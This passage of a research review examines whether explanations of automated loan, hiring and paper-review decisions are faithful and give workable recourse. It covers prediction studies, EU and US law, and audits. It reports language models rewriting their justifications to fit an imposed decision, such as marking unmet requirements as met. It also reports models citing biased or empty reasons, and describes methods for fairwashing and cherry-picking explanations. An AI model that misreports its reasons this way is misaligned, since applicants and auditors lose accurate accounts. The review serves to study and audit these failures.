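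The gain may be less useful to a refused applicant than it looks. Without explanations, readers wrongly expected the model's answer to change in 17% to 39% of the cases where it stayed the same, depending on the reader. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. If the answer stayed the same in at least half of all cases, these figures imply that more than half of each reader's gain came from those cases, whereas an applicant wants to know what will make the decision change.

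### Human readers

The readers in that study were language models, and people may gain less. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested 28 student volunteers on GPT-4's answers to the same kind of yes-or-no questions that Chen and colleagues used. The students predicted GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question, first without and then with its explanation of the original answer.

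Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. A difference that small could easily be due to chance or practice. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One student expected GPT-4 to call police officers' work dangerous because, the student wrote, an explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of a persuasive detail that can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

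Hong and Roth also used two language models as readers, and these seemed to gain far more, about 15 percentage points for the stronger one and 31 for the weaker. But the language models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while the students had to guess every time. In one typical set of questions, the weaker model's accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, while the share of questions it attempted rose from 57% to 91%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84% to 88%, so about 29 of the 33 points came from attempting more questions.

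The language models and the students made the same prediction on only about 60% of the questions that both answered. Gains measured with language models are therefore weak evidence about what an applicant would learn from a letter.

### How the choice of changed cases affects the result

The three studies differ in their conclusions partly because they asked readers to predict different things.

| | Chen and colleagues | Hong and Roth's students | *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* |
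|---|---|---|---|
| Changed cases | Questions that the explanation seems to answer | Seven kinds of follow-up question | Mostly real cases that differ in one or two facts |
| Readers | Crowd workers | 28 students | Five language models |
| Accuracy without explanation | Not measured | 61% | 64% to 75% |
| Accuracy with explanation | About 80% | 63% | 70% to 82% |

Prediction accuracy with explanations was fairly similar in the first and third studies. The two papers' descriptions of it can both be right, because Chen and colleagues found it low compared with perfect prediction, while *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found it higher than accuracy without explanations.

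Chen and colleagues also discarded every question to which the explanation implied no answer, about 41% of the yes-or-no questions their language models wrote. This makes sense for checking whether an explanation is misleading, but it leaves out cases where an explanation doesn't help. Hong and Roth kept such questions, which probably lowered their students' scores.

A changed case can also test knowledge that the explanation doesn't provide. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes an example from Chen and colleagues in which a model answers that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea and compares their weights to explain why. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, a reader has to know what weight it would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include. Cases close to the original partly avoid this problem. For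 Qwen3-32B, the normalised gain fell steadily as the number of changed facts increased.

Among Hong and Roth's seven kinds of question, explanations helped the students most when the follow-up added background facts, raising accuracy from 76% to 82%. Explanations could help little when the follow-up replaced a word such as "all" with "some", because the students already scored 82% without them. When GPT-3.5 had written the follow-up, accuracy fell from 56% to 54% with explanations.

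The follow-up questions most like a recourse test changed a condition to reverse the answer. For example, the original question might be whether uninsured people are more likely than insured people to decline a CT scan, and the follow-up whether they would be if scans were free for everyone. Students predicted GPT-4's answers to these follow-ups correctly only 36% of the time without the explanation and 40% with it, both below the 50% expected from guessing. These figures are rough, with only 100 predictions of each kind, but they suggest that people find it especially hard to predict when a change will reverse a model's answer.

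### Faithfulness or shared knowledge

An explanation can help a reader without describing how the model made its decision. Suppose a model refuses a loan, and the stated reason is that the applicant's debts are too high. The reader might predict the model's other decisions better just because the explanation is a reminder that debts usually matter to lenders, which any competent writer could have provided.

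*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that gave the same answer. The table shows the normalised gain from each.

| Model that made the decision | Its own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
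| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The other models' explanations provided between 88% and 95% of the gain, so at most about an eighth of it depended on the model explaining itself. The explanations could still be faithful. If two models both diagnose heart disease mainly from chest pain, either one's explanation could accurately describe the other's decision. But explanations could also improve predictions by conveying general medical knowledge, and the gain alone can't distinguish between these possibilities.

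The remaining advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points is small but consistent. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's emphasised low pay and a junior position. In a modified version of the case, the employee had more education and had been there longer, and GPT-5.2 changed its answer. All five readers predicted the new answer from GPT-5.2's explanation, and none did from Claude's.

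The Gemma models had the advantage too, though they don't write a reasoning trace, so it can't come only from a model's access to its own trace. Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest that models may be able to observe their own decision process, or may have learned facts about their own behaviour during training. Either could produce the gain in prediction, so Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that such tests measure only self-consistency still applies.

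If readers of a letter predict badly, the letter may be unfaithful, or it may be faithful but hard to apply. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's full set of weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but no person could use it to predict anything.

### Planning a new application

Predicting a decision is only useful to applicants if they can act on the prediction. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) tested this with people recruited online, who played career counsellors to college students whose internship applications had failed. A simple scoring formula made the decisions, and the explanations described it correctly, so the results concern how readers use explanations, not whether a model's explanations are faithful.

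Each student's résumé showed four skills, rated from zero to five stars. The formula weighted the skills 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a résumé passed if its weighted total was high enough. After reading an explanation of the refusal, the participant chose up to four courses for the student to take over three semesters. Each course added one star to a skill. The student was struggling to pay rent, so the participant had to get the student accepted quickly and earned a larger bonus for doing it sooner.

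The first experiment compared two kinds of explanation. A counterfactual gave a set of star ratings that would have won the internship. Reason codes, a format used in credit scoring, listed the three most important skills in order.

Neither the formula nor the explanations accounted for the course timetable. In half of the tasks, the advice suited the timetable. In the other half, the courses in the counterfactual took three semesters, although a different choice would have succeeded in two. Barocas and colleagues had warned about such circumstances, which matter to the applicant but do not appear in the lender's data.

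The second experiment replaced the counterfactual with a bar chart of the skills' relative weights, and the third used two counterfactuals side by side. The table compares each alternative with reason codes. The last two columns show the average time to acceptance for successful plans only, when the timetable clashed with the advice.

| Alternative | People | Accepted with reason codes | Accepted with alternative | Semesters with reason codes | Semesters with alternative |
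|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 100 | 77.2% | 78.5% | 2.47 | 2.90 |
| Bar chart of weights | 100 | 79.2% | 81.0% | 2.52 | 2.62 |
| Two counterfactuals | 102 | 72.3% | 88.1% | 2.36 | 2.95 |

Only the two counterfactuals clearly raised the success rate. But when the timetable clashed with the advice, almost all the successful plans based on counterfactuals took three semesters, compared with about half or fewer of those based on reason codes. Most participants given a counterfactual copied it, while those given a ranked list were more likely to switch to the next most important skill if the first had no early course. When the timetable suited the advice, plans based on a single counterfactual were slightly shorter than those based on reason codes (2.00 semesters against 2.08).

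About three-quarters of participants still preferred each alternative to reason codes, and many praised the counterfactuals for being specific. So readers' preferences were a poor guide to which explanation would serve the student best, much as plausibility was a poor guide to precision in Chen and colleagues' study.

The researchers designed the timetable to make the advice slow to follow, so the results show that counterfactuals can slow people down, but not how often they do. Copying the counterfactual exactly would always have succeeded, but more than a fifth of the plans based on it failed. Some participants said they had followed only part of the advice and added other courses to save a semester. If an observer treated each new application as a recourse test, a correct explanation would fail more than a fifth of the time because of how readers used it.

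### Whether people accept the advice

An applicant who finds a stated reason unconvincing may never act on it. Most recourse methods look for the smallest change that would reverse the decision, on the assumption that people prefer it. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested this assumption with 362 workers in Japan who were interested in a car loan.

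The participants imagined applying for a loan worth a third of their annual income and submitted 16 facts about themselves, such as their education, job title and working hours. Two weeks later they received a rejection and five plans for changing it. On seven-point scales, they rated whether each plan was a reasonable explanation of the rejection and whether they would carry it out. Tominaga and colleagues measured a plan's distance by the number of facts it changed and, separately, by the total size of the changes after dividing each one by that fact's range.

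Across 1,738 ratings, neither measure of distance was related to how reasonable people found the explanation. Some people distrusted small changes. When told that a university degree instead of a junior college degree would have secured the loan, one participant replied, "That's it?" Others accepted drastic plans as a fair judgment of their own shortcomings. People were less willing to act as plans became more demanding, but their willingness levelled off beyond a certain distance.

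The imaginary lender rejected all the participants because it refused any loan above a quarter of the applicant's income, but none of the plans mentioned income. Tominaga and colleagues had built the plans from the profiles of people who earned enough, listing other ways in which those people differed from the participant. One plan was for an employee to become the company's president, and the participant gave it the highest possible rating as an explanation.

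That promotion would probably have raised the participant's income enough to get the loan, although changing only the job title on the form would not have changed the decision. A successful reapplication could therefore have made a false explanation look true, as in Karimi and colleagues' salary and savings example. But nobody in the study reapplied, so the study shows only what people find convincing and say they would do.

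### From the laboratory to a real refusal

Upadhyay and colleagues' study shows that ordinary people can often turn a correct explanation into a successful application. But the task left room for error, because the scoring formula let strength in one skill make up for weakness in another, and seven combinations of courses would have worked for each student. The family in the public-housing case has only one combination that works, and Arunkumar V's simulated applicants almost never found such a combination from a letter that gave a single reason. These studies did not test whether people would do better.

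None of these studies shows whether a person can act successfully on a language model's account of its own refusal, or learn from the result whether that account was faithful. Readers in the prediction studies saw explanations that language models gave of their own decisions, but never acted on them. The people who planned applications were given explanations of a simple formula.

Real applicants would also find the test harder to run. The participants in Upadhyay and colleagues' study were not the refused students themselves, and they could add a star with a click. A real applicant may need months to pay off debts, and then gets only one result, with no matched control. To find out what applicants can learn for themselves, researchers would have to follow people from a real refusal to their next application and record everything that changed in between.

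## Denial notices and audits in lending and hiring

A refused borrower usually learns the stated reason from a notice the lender must send by law. In the United States, this duty comes from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and from Regulation B, which implements the Act. Shanklin and colleagues recount that Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. The notices were also meant to help applicants correct errors in their records and learn where their applications fell short.

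The rules require faithful reasons, but they don't require that acting on those reasons will change the decision, even though that last aim might suggest it should. The CFPB's *Interp 9*, the official commentary on Regulation B, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender using a scoring system also can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason. A notice can therefore comply with these rules and still fail the recourse test.

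The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but says that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. This guidance works better for scoring formulas in which a few factors explain most of the shortfall than for refusals with many separate grounds. By the hitting-set argument, someone refused for five reasons that share no facts has to address all five, so a notice that lists only four can't give recourse, even if it is accurate.

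The CFPB confirmed in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that lenders must give accurate reasons even when a complex algorithm makes the decision. It withdrew both circulars in 2025, along with much of its other guidance. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the statute and the official commentary did not change, so the duty remains. In April 2026, the CFPB published a final rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending practice could count as discrimination because of its unequal results, even if the lender didn't intend them. The rule kept the notice requirements and the ban on treating applicants differently because of characteristics such as race.

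### Which reasons are "principal"

Regulation B lets lenders choose a method for picking the principal reasons, and reasonable methods can disagree. Shanklin and colleagues examine B-Shap, a version of SHAP that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed. It compares the applicant's risk score with that of an approved reference profile and divides the difference among the factors. It switches the factors from the reference values to the applicant's values in every possible order, then averages each factor's effect across the orders. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

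In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to the risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit checks add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Share under B-Shap | Fall in risk score if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
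| Recent credit checks | 2.5 | 2.5 |

B-Shap splits the 4 points equally, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and credit checks. A method that ranked factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would list the other two factors. If the lender's figure for credit use were wrong, the B-Shap notice would give the applicant no reason to check that figure.

The recourse test doesn't consistently favour either notice. If the applicant's score is 3.5 points above the limit for approval, correcting the credit use alone would win the loan, but correcting either factor in the B-Shap notice alone would not. If the score is 5 points above the limit, correcting both factors in the B-Shap notice removes 5.5 points, which is enough for approval, while correcting both factors in the other notice removes only 4. The result depends on how far the applicant is from approval and whether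 the tester changes the factors separately or together.

The purpose of the notice partly settles which reference profile to use. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the profile should be near the approval threshold, because the notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them. One of the two methods suggested in the commentary does this by comparing the applicant with people who only just passed. In their illustration, however, the Wells Fargo researchers used a profile at a favourable 75th percentile on every feature. Applicants would then learn how they differ from a strong borrower, when they may only need to match a borderline one.

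How to treat the joint effects of several factors remains an open question. The aim of helping applicants supports naming the factor whose correction would help most, but no rule defines a principal reason that way. Ranking factors by their separate effects would also give each one a score of zero in some cases where more than one factor was enough to cause the denial by itself.

### What European law asks for

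The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. The person can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, have a human review the decision, and contest it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what such information must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, because the customer could not understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result.

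That would be a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and colleagues proposed for European data-protection law in 2017. It is closer to the recourse test than anything in Regulation B, because someone with access to the system could vary the data and check the claim. But the court gave it as an example of a sufficient explanation and did not require it. The variation also does not have to be one the person can make, so "ten years older" could be a sufficient answer.

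If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, the judgment requires it to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. A regulator might therefore be able to test an explanation even when the applicant can't.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems the right to ask the organisation using the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The systems covered include those used for credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits. Unlike the GDPR right, this right also applies when a person made the final decision with the system's help. Article 86 does not require that changing one of those elements would change the result.

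Under the Act as adopted, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules that define high-risk systems and set their main requirements. For uses such as lending and hiring, the delay would last until December 2027 at the latest. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, but the right it grants covers only high-risk systems, so delaying the definition would make it doubtful whether applicants could rely on the right before then.

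### Changing the stated drivers of a credit score

In its 2022 circular, the CFPB reminded lenders to check the accuracy of any method that approximates a complex model to explain it. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) shows what such a check could look like. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, and researchers at Stanford collaborated on the study. They tested conventional credit models, so the explanations came from separate tools, not the models themselves.

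The researchers trained several models on US credit-bureau records from 2009 to 2017. They selected 3,000 credit-card applicants whose predicted risk of default was above 10%, which they treated as grounds for refusal. Tools from five companies and four open-source tools each identified the four features that contributed most to each refusal.

In the first test, the researchers looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on those four features. If the model accepted that applicant, something other than the four features must have mattered. In the second, a recourse test, they moved the four features in a favourable direction where possible and ran the model again. As controls, they did the same with four random features and with the four features most closely correlated with the named ones.

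| | Complex models: look-alikes accepted | Complex models: refusals reversed | Simple model: look-alikes accepted | Simple model: refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools using the largest positive SHAP values | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| Tools using LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Four random features | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

The SHAP tools in the first row did much better than chance. For the complex models, changing the features the tools named also lowered the predicted risk more than changing the correlated features did. Changing the named features reversed only 13% of refusals on average, and 15% for the best tool, but the comparison with random features shows that the tools had found features that mattered. A tester who looked only at the raw pass rate might miss this and conclude that about 87% of the reasons were false.

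Blattner and colleagues give several explanations for the low rate. The complex models used hundreds of features, so any four had limited influence, and some applicants were far from the threshold. The edits also kept each feature within the range found in the data. Features in a credit file tend to move together, but the test changed only the named ones. This correlation also helps explain why the look-alikes did so badly, since people who match on four features tend to resemble each other on related ones.

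Lenders usually translate features into broader reasons before writing to the applicant, and the study did not test that step. A reason such as "high balances" might perform better than any single feature if the applicant improved everything it covers. But reducing hundreds of features to four phrases could hide some of the important ones.

### From reasons to a route to approval

Blattner and colleagues also asked companies for changes that would lead to approval within 12 months, ideally no more than four. They told the companies which features people can change and how much those features usually change in a year. For the simple logistic model, an average of 80% of applicants would have been approved after the proposed changes, with a range of 6% to 100% across tools. The averages for the two complex models were 36% and 27%.

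Higher success rates for the complex models required unrealistic advice. The most successful tool reversed 98% of one complex model's refusals, but it proposed an average of 235 changes per applicant. For the other complex model, the most successful tool reversed 73% of refusals and proposed an average of 538 changes. Across all the tools, between a quarter and almost half of the changes proposed for these models were larger than any change the researchers had seen over a year.

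The routes often had little to do with the original reasons. For about a third of applicants, a company's list of reasons and its list of changes had no feature in common. This supports Karimi and colleagues' distinction between "why was I rejected?" and "what can I do?" A lender whose notices listed the changes instead of the reasons might help more applicants get credit, but would risk breaking the rule that notices must give the factors behind the decision.

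### Language models and real mortgage applications

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) audited language models that both decided on mortgage applications and gave the reasons. The audit used 8,373 real applications that US lenders had denied, all for homes in neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. The researchers made a second version of each application, keeping the income, loan and debts the same but replacing the neighbourhood's details with those of a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. Four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters approved or denied each version and, for denials, chose from nine standard reason codes.

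Three of the four models denied the original version clearly more often than the altered one. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap, on applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where it denied 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the altered versions. The table gives each model's average gap across states and groups, and an example of how its reasons differed when it denied both versions.

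| Model | Average gap in denial rate | Example of a reason cited more often for the original version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 points | Collateral: 39.7% v. 25.4% (Hispanic neighbourhoods, New York) |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 points | Credit history: 52.6% v. 45.9% (Black neighbourhoods, Georgia) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 points | Incomplete application: 78.1% v. 66.7% (Black neighbourhoods, Illinois) |
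| Mistral-7B | 0.6 points | "Other": 51.3% v. 7.7% (Hispanic neighbourhoods, New York) |

When Mistral denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the original and 2.56 for the altered version. An auditor who checked only its decisions would miss this difference and find the model almost fair.

The credit-history result is the most revealing for a recourse test, because the applications contained no information about credit history. An applicant who spent a year repairing their credit record would submit the same application, and the model would refuse it again because it always chose its most probable answer. The model may have cited "credit history" to indicate that the information was missing, but that would not explain why it cited this reason more often for some neighbourhoods.

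The loan was the same size relative to the home's value in both versions, so the neighbourhood must have caused the difference in how often the model cited collateral. A larger deposit might still have won approval, in which case the collateral reason would pass the recourse test without revealing the neighbourhood's influence. The audit did not test this, because it changed only the neighbourhood, not the facts that the models cited.

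Telling the models to be fair had mixed effects. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood, its average gap fell from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but the model began to cite credit history more often for the original versions. A general instruction to comply with fair-lending law increased the use of "Other" as a reason. Out of 60 combinations of model, state and group, the number in which "Other" was significantly more common for the original version rose from 20 to 35. "Other" doesn't tell an applicant what to change or give a tester anything to check. Agarwal and colleagues note that it comes close to breaking Regulation B's requirement that reasons be specific.

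The size of these effects may not carry over to real lending. The applications lacked credit scores, savings and employment records, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood. The researchers also used a prompt format that three of the models were not trained on, and they tested no large commercial models.

### Résumés with the same qualifications

A rejected job candidate who gains a missing skill will probably also rewrite their résumé, and the rewriting alone may affect the result. Chen and Xiao (2026) measured this effect in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each one's résumé in five forms: the original in bullet points, a wordier version, one in paragraphs, one polished in the style of an AI system, and one damaged as if by faulty file conversion.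 A program discarded any version that lost a required fact or added a new skill.

In this study, language models scored each résumé separately, and a "decision" was which of two candidates for the same job scored higher. This is not exactly the same as accepting or rejecting a candidate. When both résumés were put into the same new form, between 28.5% and 45.6% of decisions changed, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B ranked the stronger candidate higher most often, in 78.1% of pairs, but 29.6% of its decisions still changed.

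Some of these changes may be trivial, such as a tie becoming a narrow lead. But only about a fifth of the pairs matched candidates of the same standard, so such pairs can't account for all the changes. The results suggest that a recourse test on a résumé needs a control edit that rewrites the text to a similar extent without adding the skill. The study's percentages can't serve as that control, because a model could change its ranking of two candidates while rejecting both.

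In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) started with résumés that met every requirement for 14 jobs, then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones. Removing a required qualification is the recourse test in reverse, since a model that treats the qualification as essential should then reject the candidate.

MiniMax-M3 gave a résumé for a software engineering job an average score of 72.0. Removing three required qualifications lowered the average to 59.5, and adding three preferred ones raised it to 81.2. But when asked for a yes-or-no decision, the model shortlisted every version every time. A tester who recorded only the decision would conclude that the qualifications had no influence, though the decision may be all that matters to a candidate.

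The models' checklists of what a résumé contained were also unreliable. After the researchers removed three required qualifications, DeepSeek-V4-Pro flagged 87% of the gaps but MiniMax-M3 flagged only 26%. If a company used such a checklist to write its rejection letters, the letters could leave out many of the qualifications a candidate lacked.

Roy and colleagues also checked whether the models' justifications stayed consistent when someone without permission told the models to change a result. The justifications developed new faults in all 93 cases where the decision was reversed, but in only 8 of the 2,098 cases where it stayed the same. Some models changed their account of the résumé to fit the new decision, for example by marking an unmet requirement as met. Others gave reasons that supported the opposite decision.

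The second figure is less surprising than it looks, because if the original decision was right, no justification for the opposite one can agree with both the résumé and the hiring rules. The first figure shows that decisions and justifications usually agreed when the decision was stable. But as Roy and colleagues acknowledge, this agreement doesn't show how a model reached its decision.

### Papers revised and scored again

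Neither hiring study had candidates correct a stated fault and apply again. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) did this with scientific papers. Language models acted as reviewers for a machine-learning conference, scoring each paper out of 10 and explaining its faults. If a paper averaged less than 6, another language model revised it in response to the reviews and the reviewers scored it again, for up to six rounds. The current version of the study uses models from 2026 as reviewers, including GPT-5.5.

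The first revision raised the average score of human-written papers from 4.99 to 5.29 with GPT-5.5 as the reviewer, from 5.21 to 5.47 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and from 5.77 to 6.04 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Correcting the stated faults seems to have worked, although two of the three averages were still below the acceptance threshold.

A check of 22 of the revised papers casts doubt on that conclusion. The researchers listed the criticisms that had disappeared from the second set of reviews and asked people whether the revisions had dealt with them. The researchers excluded 56 criticisms that rewriting could not fix, such as requests for new experiments. Of the other 174, the revisions had dealt with only 81, or 47%. The reviewers had dropped the rest even though the faults remained. So when a stated reason disappears after a resubmission, the applicant may not have fixed the problem.

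Better prose may account for much of the gain. In a separate test, a language model polished 40% of the text of human-written papers without changing their content, and the average score rose by 0.25, from 5.69 to 5.94. The gains after the first revision were similar, at 0.26 to 0.30, but the comparison is rough because the two tests used different sets of papers. Chance may also explain part of the gain, since papers selected for their low scores tend to do better when scored a second time.

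Some papers gained nothing from repeated revision. Many of those that still scored poorly after six rounds were about the failures or risks of AI systems. With GPT-5.5 as the reviewer, their average score fell from 5.00 to 4.75 over five revisions. This is not surprising in itself, since Li and colleagues picked these papers because their scores had stayed low. But they also compared papers on such topics with papers that proposed new methods and had received the same scores from human reviewers. All three models scored the papers about failures and risks 0.31 to 0.48 points lower.

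A paper's subject therefore seems to have affected its score, and correcting the paper's other faults would not remove that effect. Its authors would have to write about something else, much as a borrower could satisfy a lender by asking for a different loan.

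## Demonstrations that a system can pass with misleading reasons

As far as anyone knows, nobody designed the systems in those audits to mislead. But a lender can have a motive to mislead, because a refused applicant could use an honest explanation as evidence of discrimination in court. Researchers have therefore built deliberately misleading systems to see which checks they can pass. Applicants can game a system too, but these demonstrations concern deception by the organisation that gives the reasons.

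### Reasons invented for one case

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare an online decision system to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour. He hides this by telling one person that the club doesn't allow white shoes. The person is wearing white shoes and didn't get in, so the reason fits everything they know.

Le Merrer and Trédan prove that an online service can always give a misleading reason for a refusal. Suppose it decides with a rule C that uses both legitimate facts and facts it wants to hide. It can explain each refusal with a different rule, C′, that uses only the legitimate facts and gives the same answer for this applicant. Half of all possible legitimate rules would work, because reversing every answer of a rule that fits the case gives one that doesn't, and vice versa. An applicant who sees one decision and one reason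 cannot tell whether the service used C or C′.

This trick works because the applicant sees only one case, and a recourse test adds a second. If the applicant comes back in black shoes and the bouncer refuses again, the first reason looks doubtful. But the bouncer can invent another reason to fit the second refusal, or the club might really have two rules, like the housing agency.

Comparing several people's cases reveals more than examining one. If one person is refused entry for wearing white shoes and another is admitted in white shoes, then white shoes alone can't have guaranteed the refusal. Le Merrer and Trédan call two cases an incoherent pair if they have the same legitimate facts but different outcomes. A rule has at least one such pair if and only if it depends on the hidden facts.

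Finding a pair can take many attempts. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 bank customers, and treated four features as the ones to hide: employment, sex and marital status, age, and whether the customer was a foreigner. Replacing all four with another customer's values changed 4.25% of predictions, while replacing only sex and marital status changed 0.27%.

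If a share p of pairs is incoherent, the chance that n random pairs include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Finding at least one with 99% confidence would take 107 pairs for all four features and 1,704 for sex and marital status. Le Merrer and Trédan give 160 and 2,555, but those numbers correspond to 99.9% confidence. Either way, one refused customer could not submit that many applications, and a service can block people who try.

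### True reasons chosen to hide another

An invented reason may fail a recourse test, so a lender that wants to pass would do better to pick a true one.

Suppose the car-loan lender refuses men whose debt payments exceed 55% of their income, and women whose payments exceed 40%. Our applicant is a woman who earns $3,000 a month and pays $1,500 on debts, or 50%. Two counterfactual explanations are both true:

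- With debt payments of $1,200, she would have got the loan.
- As a man with the same finances, she would have got the loan.

The lender sends her the first reason, which says she needs to cut her debt payments by $300 a month. She pays down her debts, applies again and gets the loan. The reason also passes a comparison with a matched control edit, because an irrelevant change to her file would not have helped. Everything in the letter was true and the advice worked, but she still doesn't know that a man would not have needed to make that cut.

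Comparing her case with a man's would expose the lender's rule without proving the letter false. If a man with debts at 50% gets the loan, that contradicts "we refuse anyone above 40%" but not the letter's claim that "you would have been approved at 40%".

A program can generate thousands of counterfactuals for a single decision, and the provider can choose one that suits its interests. *Explanation Hacking* (Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, 2024) compares this to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a publishable result. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a 65-year-old a loan mainly because of age. The bank could say so, or it could say that the applicant would have got the loan with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income.

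The bank can end up with the second explanation without bad intentions. Recourse methods such as the one by Ustun and colleagues suggest only changes a person can make, so they leave out age and gender by design.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also object that recourse can shift responsibility onto the wrong person. They imagine a fire that spreads quickly through a block of flats because the developer used illegally flammable materials. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept no furniture or books along the walls and had installed fountains instead.

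Sullivan and Kasirzadeh conclude that explanations should first help people understand the decision, even when nobody can change the main reason for it. Defenders of recourse argue that people need to know what they can do to plan their lives. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh reply that it also helps people to know which options they don't have. A letter could give both the main reason and workable advice, but a lender whose main reason is unlawful has little incentive to disclose it.

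Money can also be a motive for giving misleading reasons. In *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023) imagine lenders selling advertising space next to their explanations. They simulated this on the German Credit dataset and scaled the results to 75.5 million US credit-card applications a year. Simulated revenue was about $4.5 million without steering and $9.4 million when the program favoured explanations that mentioned housing, property, telephone or employment. Adding an unnecessary but valuable feature to the explanations raised it to $11.2 million, and the resulting advice would still work in most cases.

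These amounts depend heavily on the assumption that advertisers would pay ten times as much for those four features. But the simulation shows that a lender would often have several valid explanations to choose from.

### Catching selective explanations

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an auditor could catch this kind of selection. In its experiments on census data, a provider generated ten counterfactuals for each person and avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the model, the software and the provider's stated rule for choosing among the ten.

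The result depended on which rule the provider claimed to follow. If it claimed to choose the counterfactual closest to the person's real case, the auditor could see that it had not always done so. If it claimed to change as few facts as possible, the auditor found no violations in the first ten cases and had to check 100 to find eight.

Counting changed facts is a weak check because many counterfactuals change the same number of facts. Both explanations in the car-loan example change one fact, so the lender could choose the one about debts every time and still pass.

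Comparing the general quality of explanations doesn't solve the problem either, because random choices by the program that generated the counterfactuals affected the results enough to make selection hard to detect. Hinns and colleagues compared runs that could change any feature with runs that could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the restricted explanations changed fewer features on average, so they looked better.

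### Biased models that look fair

A provider can also manipulate explanations to pass an auditor's check that a system treats groups equally. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) uses its title word to mean giving a false impression that a model respects ethical values. Its method relies on the fact that many simple sets of rules can imitate a complicated model about equally well, though some look much fairer than others. A company can show an auditor the fairest-looking set.

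Aïvodji and colleagues trained one model to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 and another to predict whether offenders would reoffend. They imagined that a group of people had sued the company that used the models and demanded an explanation. The gap in the table is the difference in how often two groups received a given prediction. The groups were men and women for income, and two racial groups for reoffending.

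| | Gap in the real model | Gap in the rules shown | Predictions on which they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| Reoffending | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

An auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important feature in the real income model and the least important in the rules. For reoffending, it ranked race fifth in the real model and thirteenth in the rules.

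Misleading explanations were even easier to find for individual decisions. Aïvodji and colleagues looked at 2,634 women who got the unfavourable prediction from the income model, and for whom the model's predictions for similar people showed a gender gap of more than five points. For every woman, they found a set of rules that gave her the same prediction but had no gender gap among similar people.

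The rules fitted new people slightly less well than they fitted the group that had sued, so they might start to fail if more people joined the lawsuit. A recourse test, which Aïvodji and colleagues did not try, might also expose them, because it resubmits the changed case to the real model, and the rules only have to match that model on the original facts.

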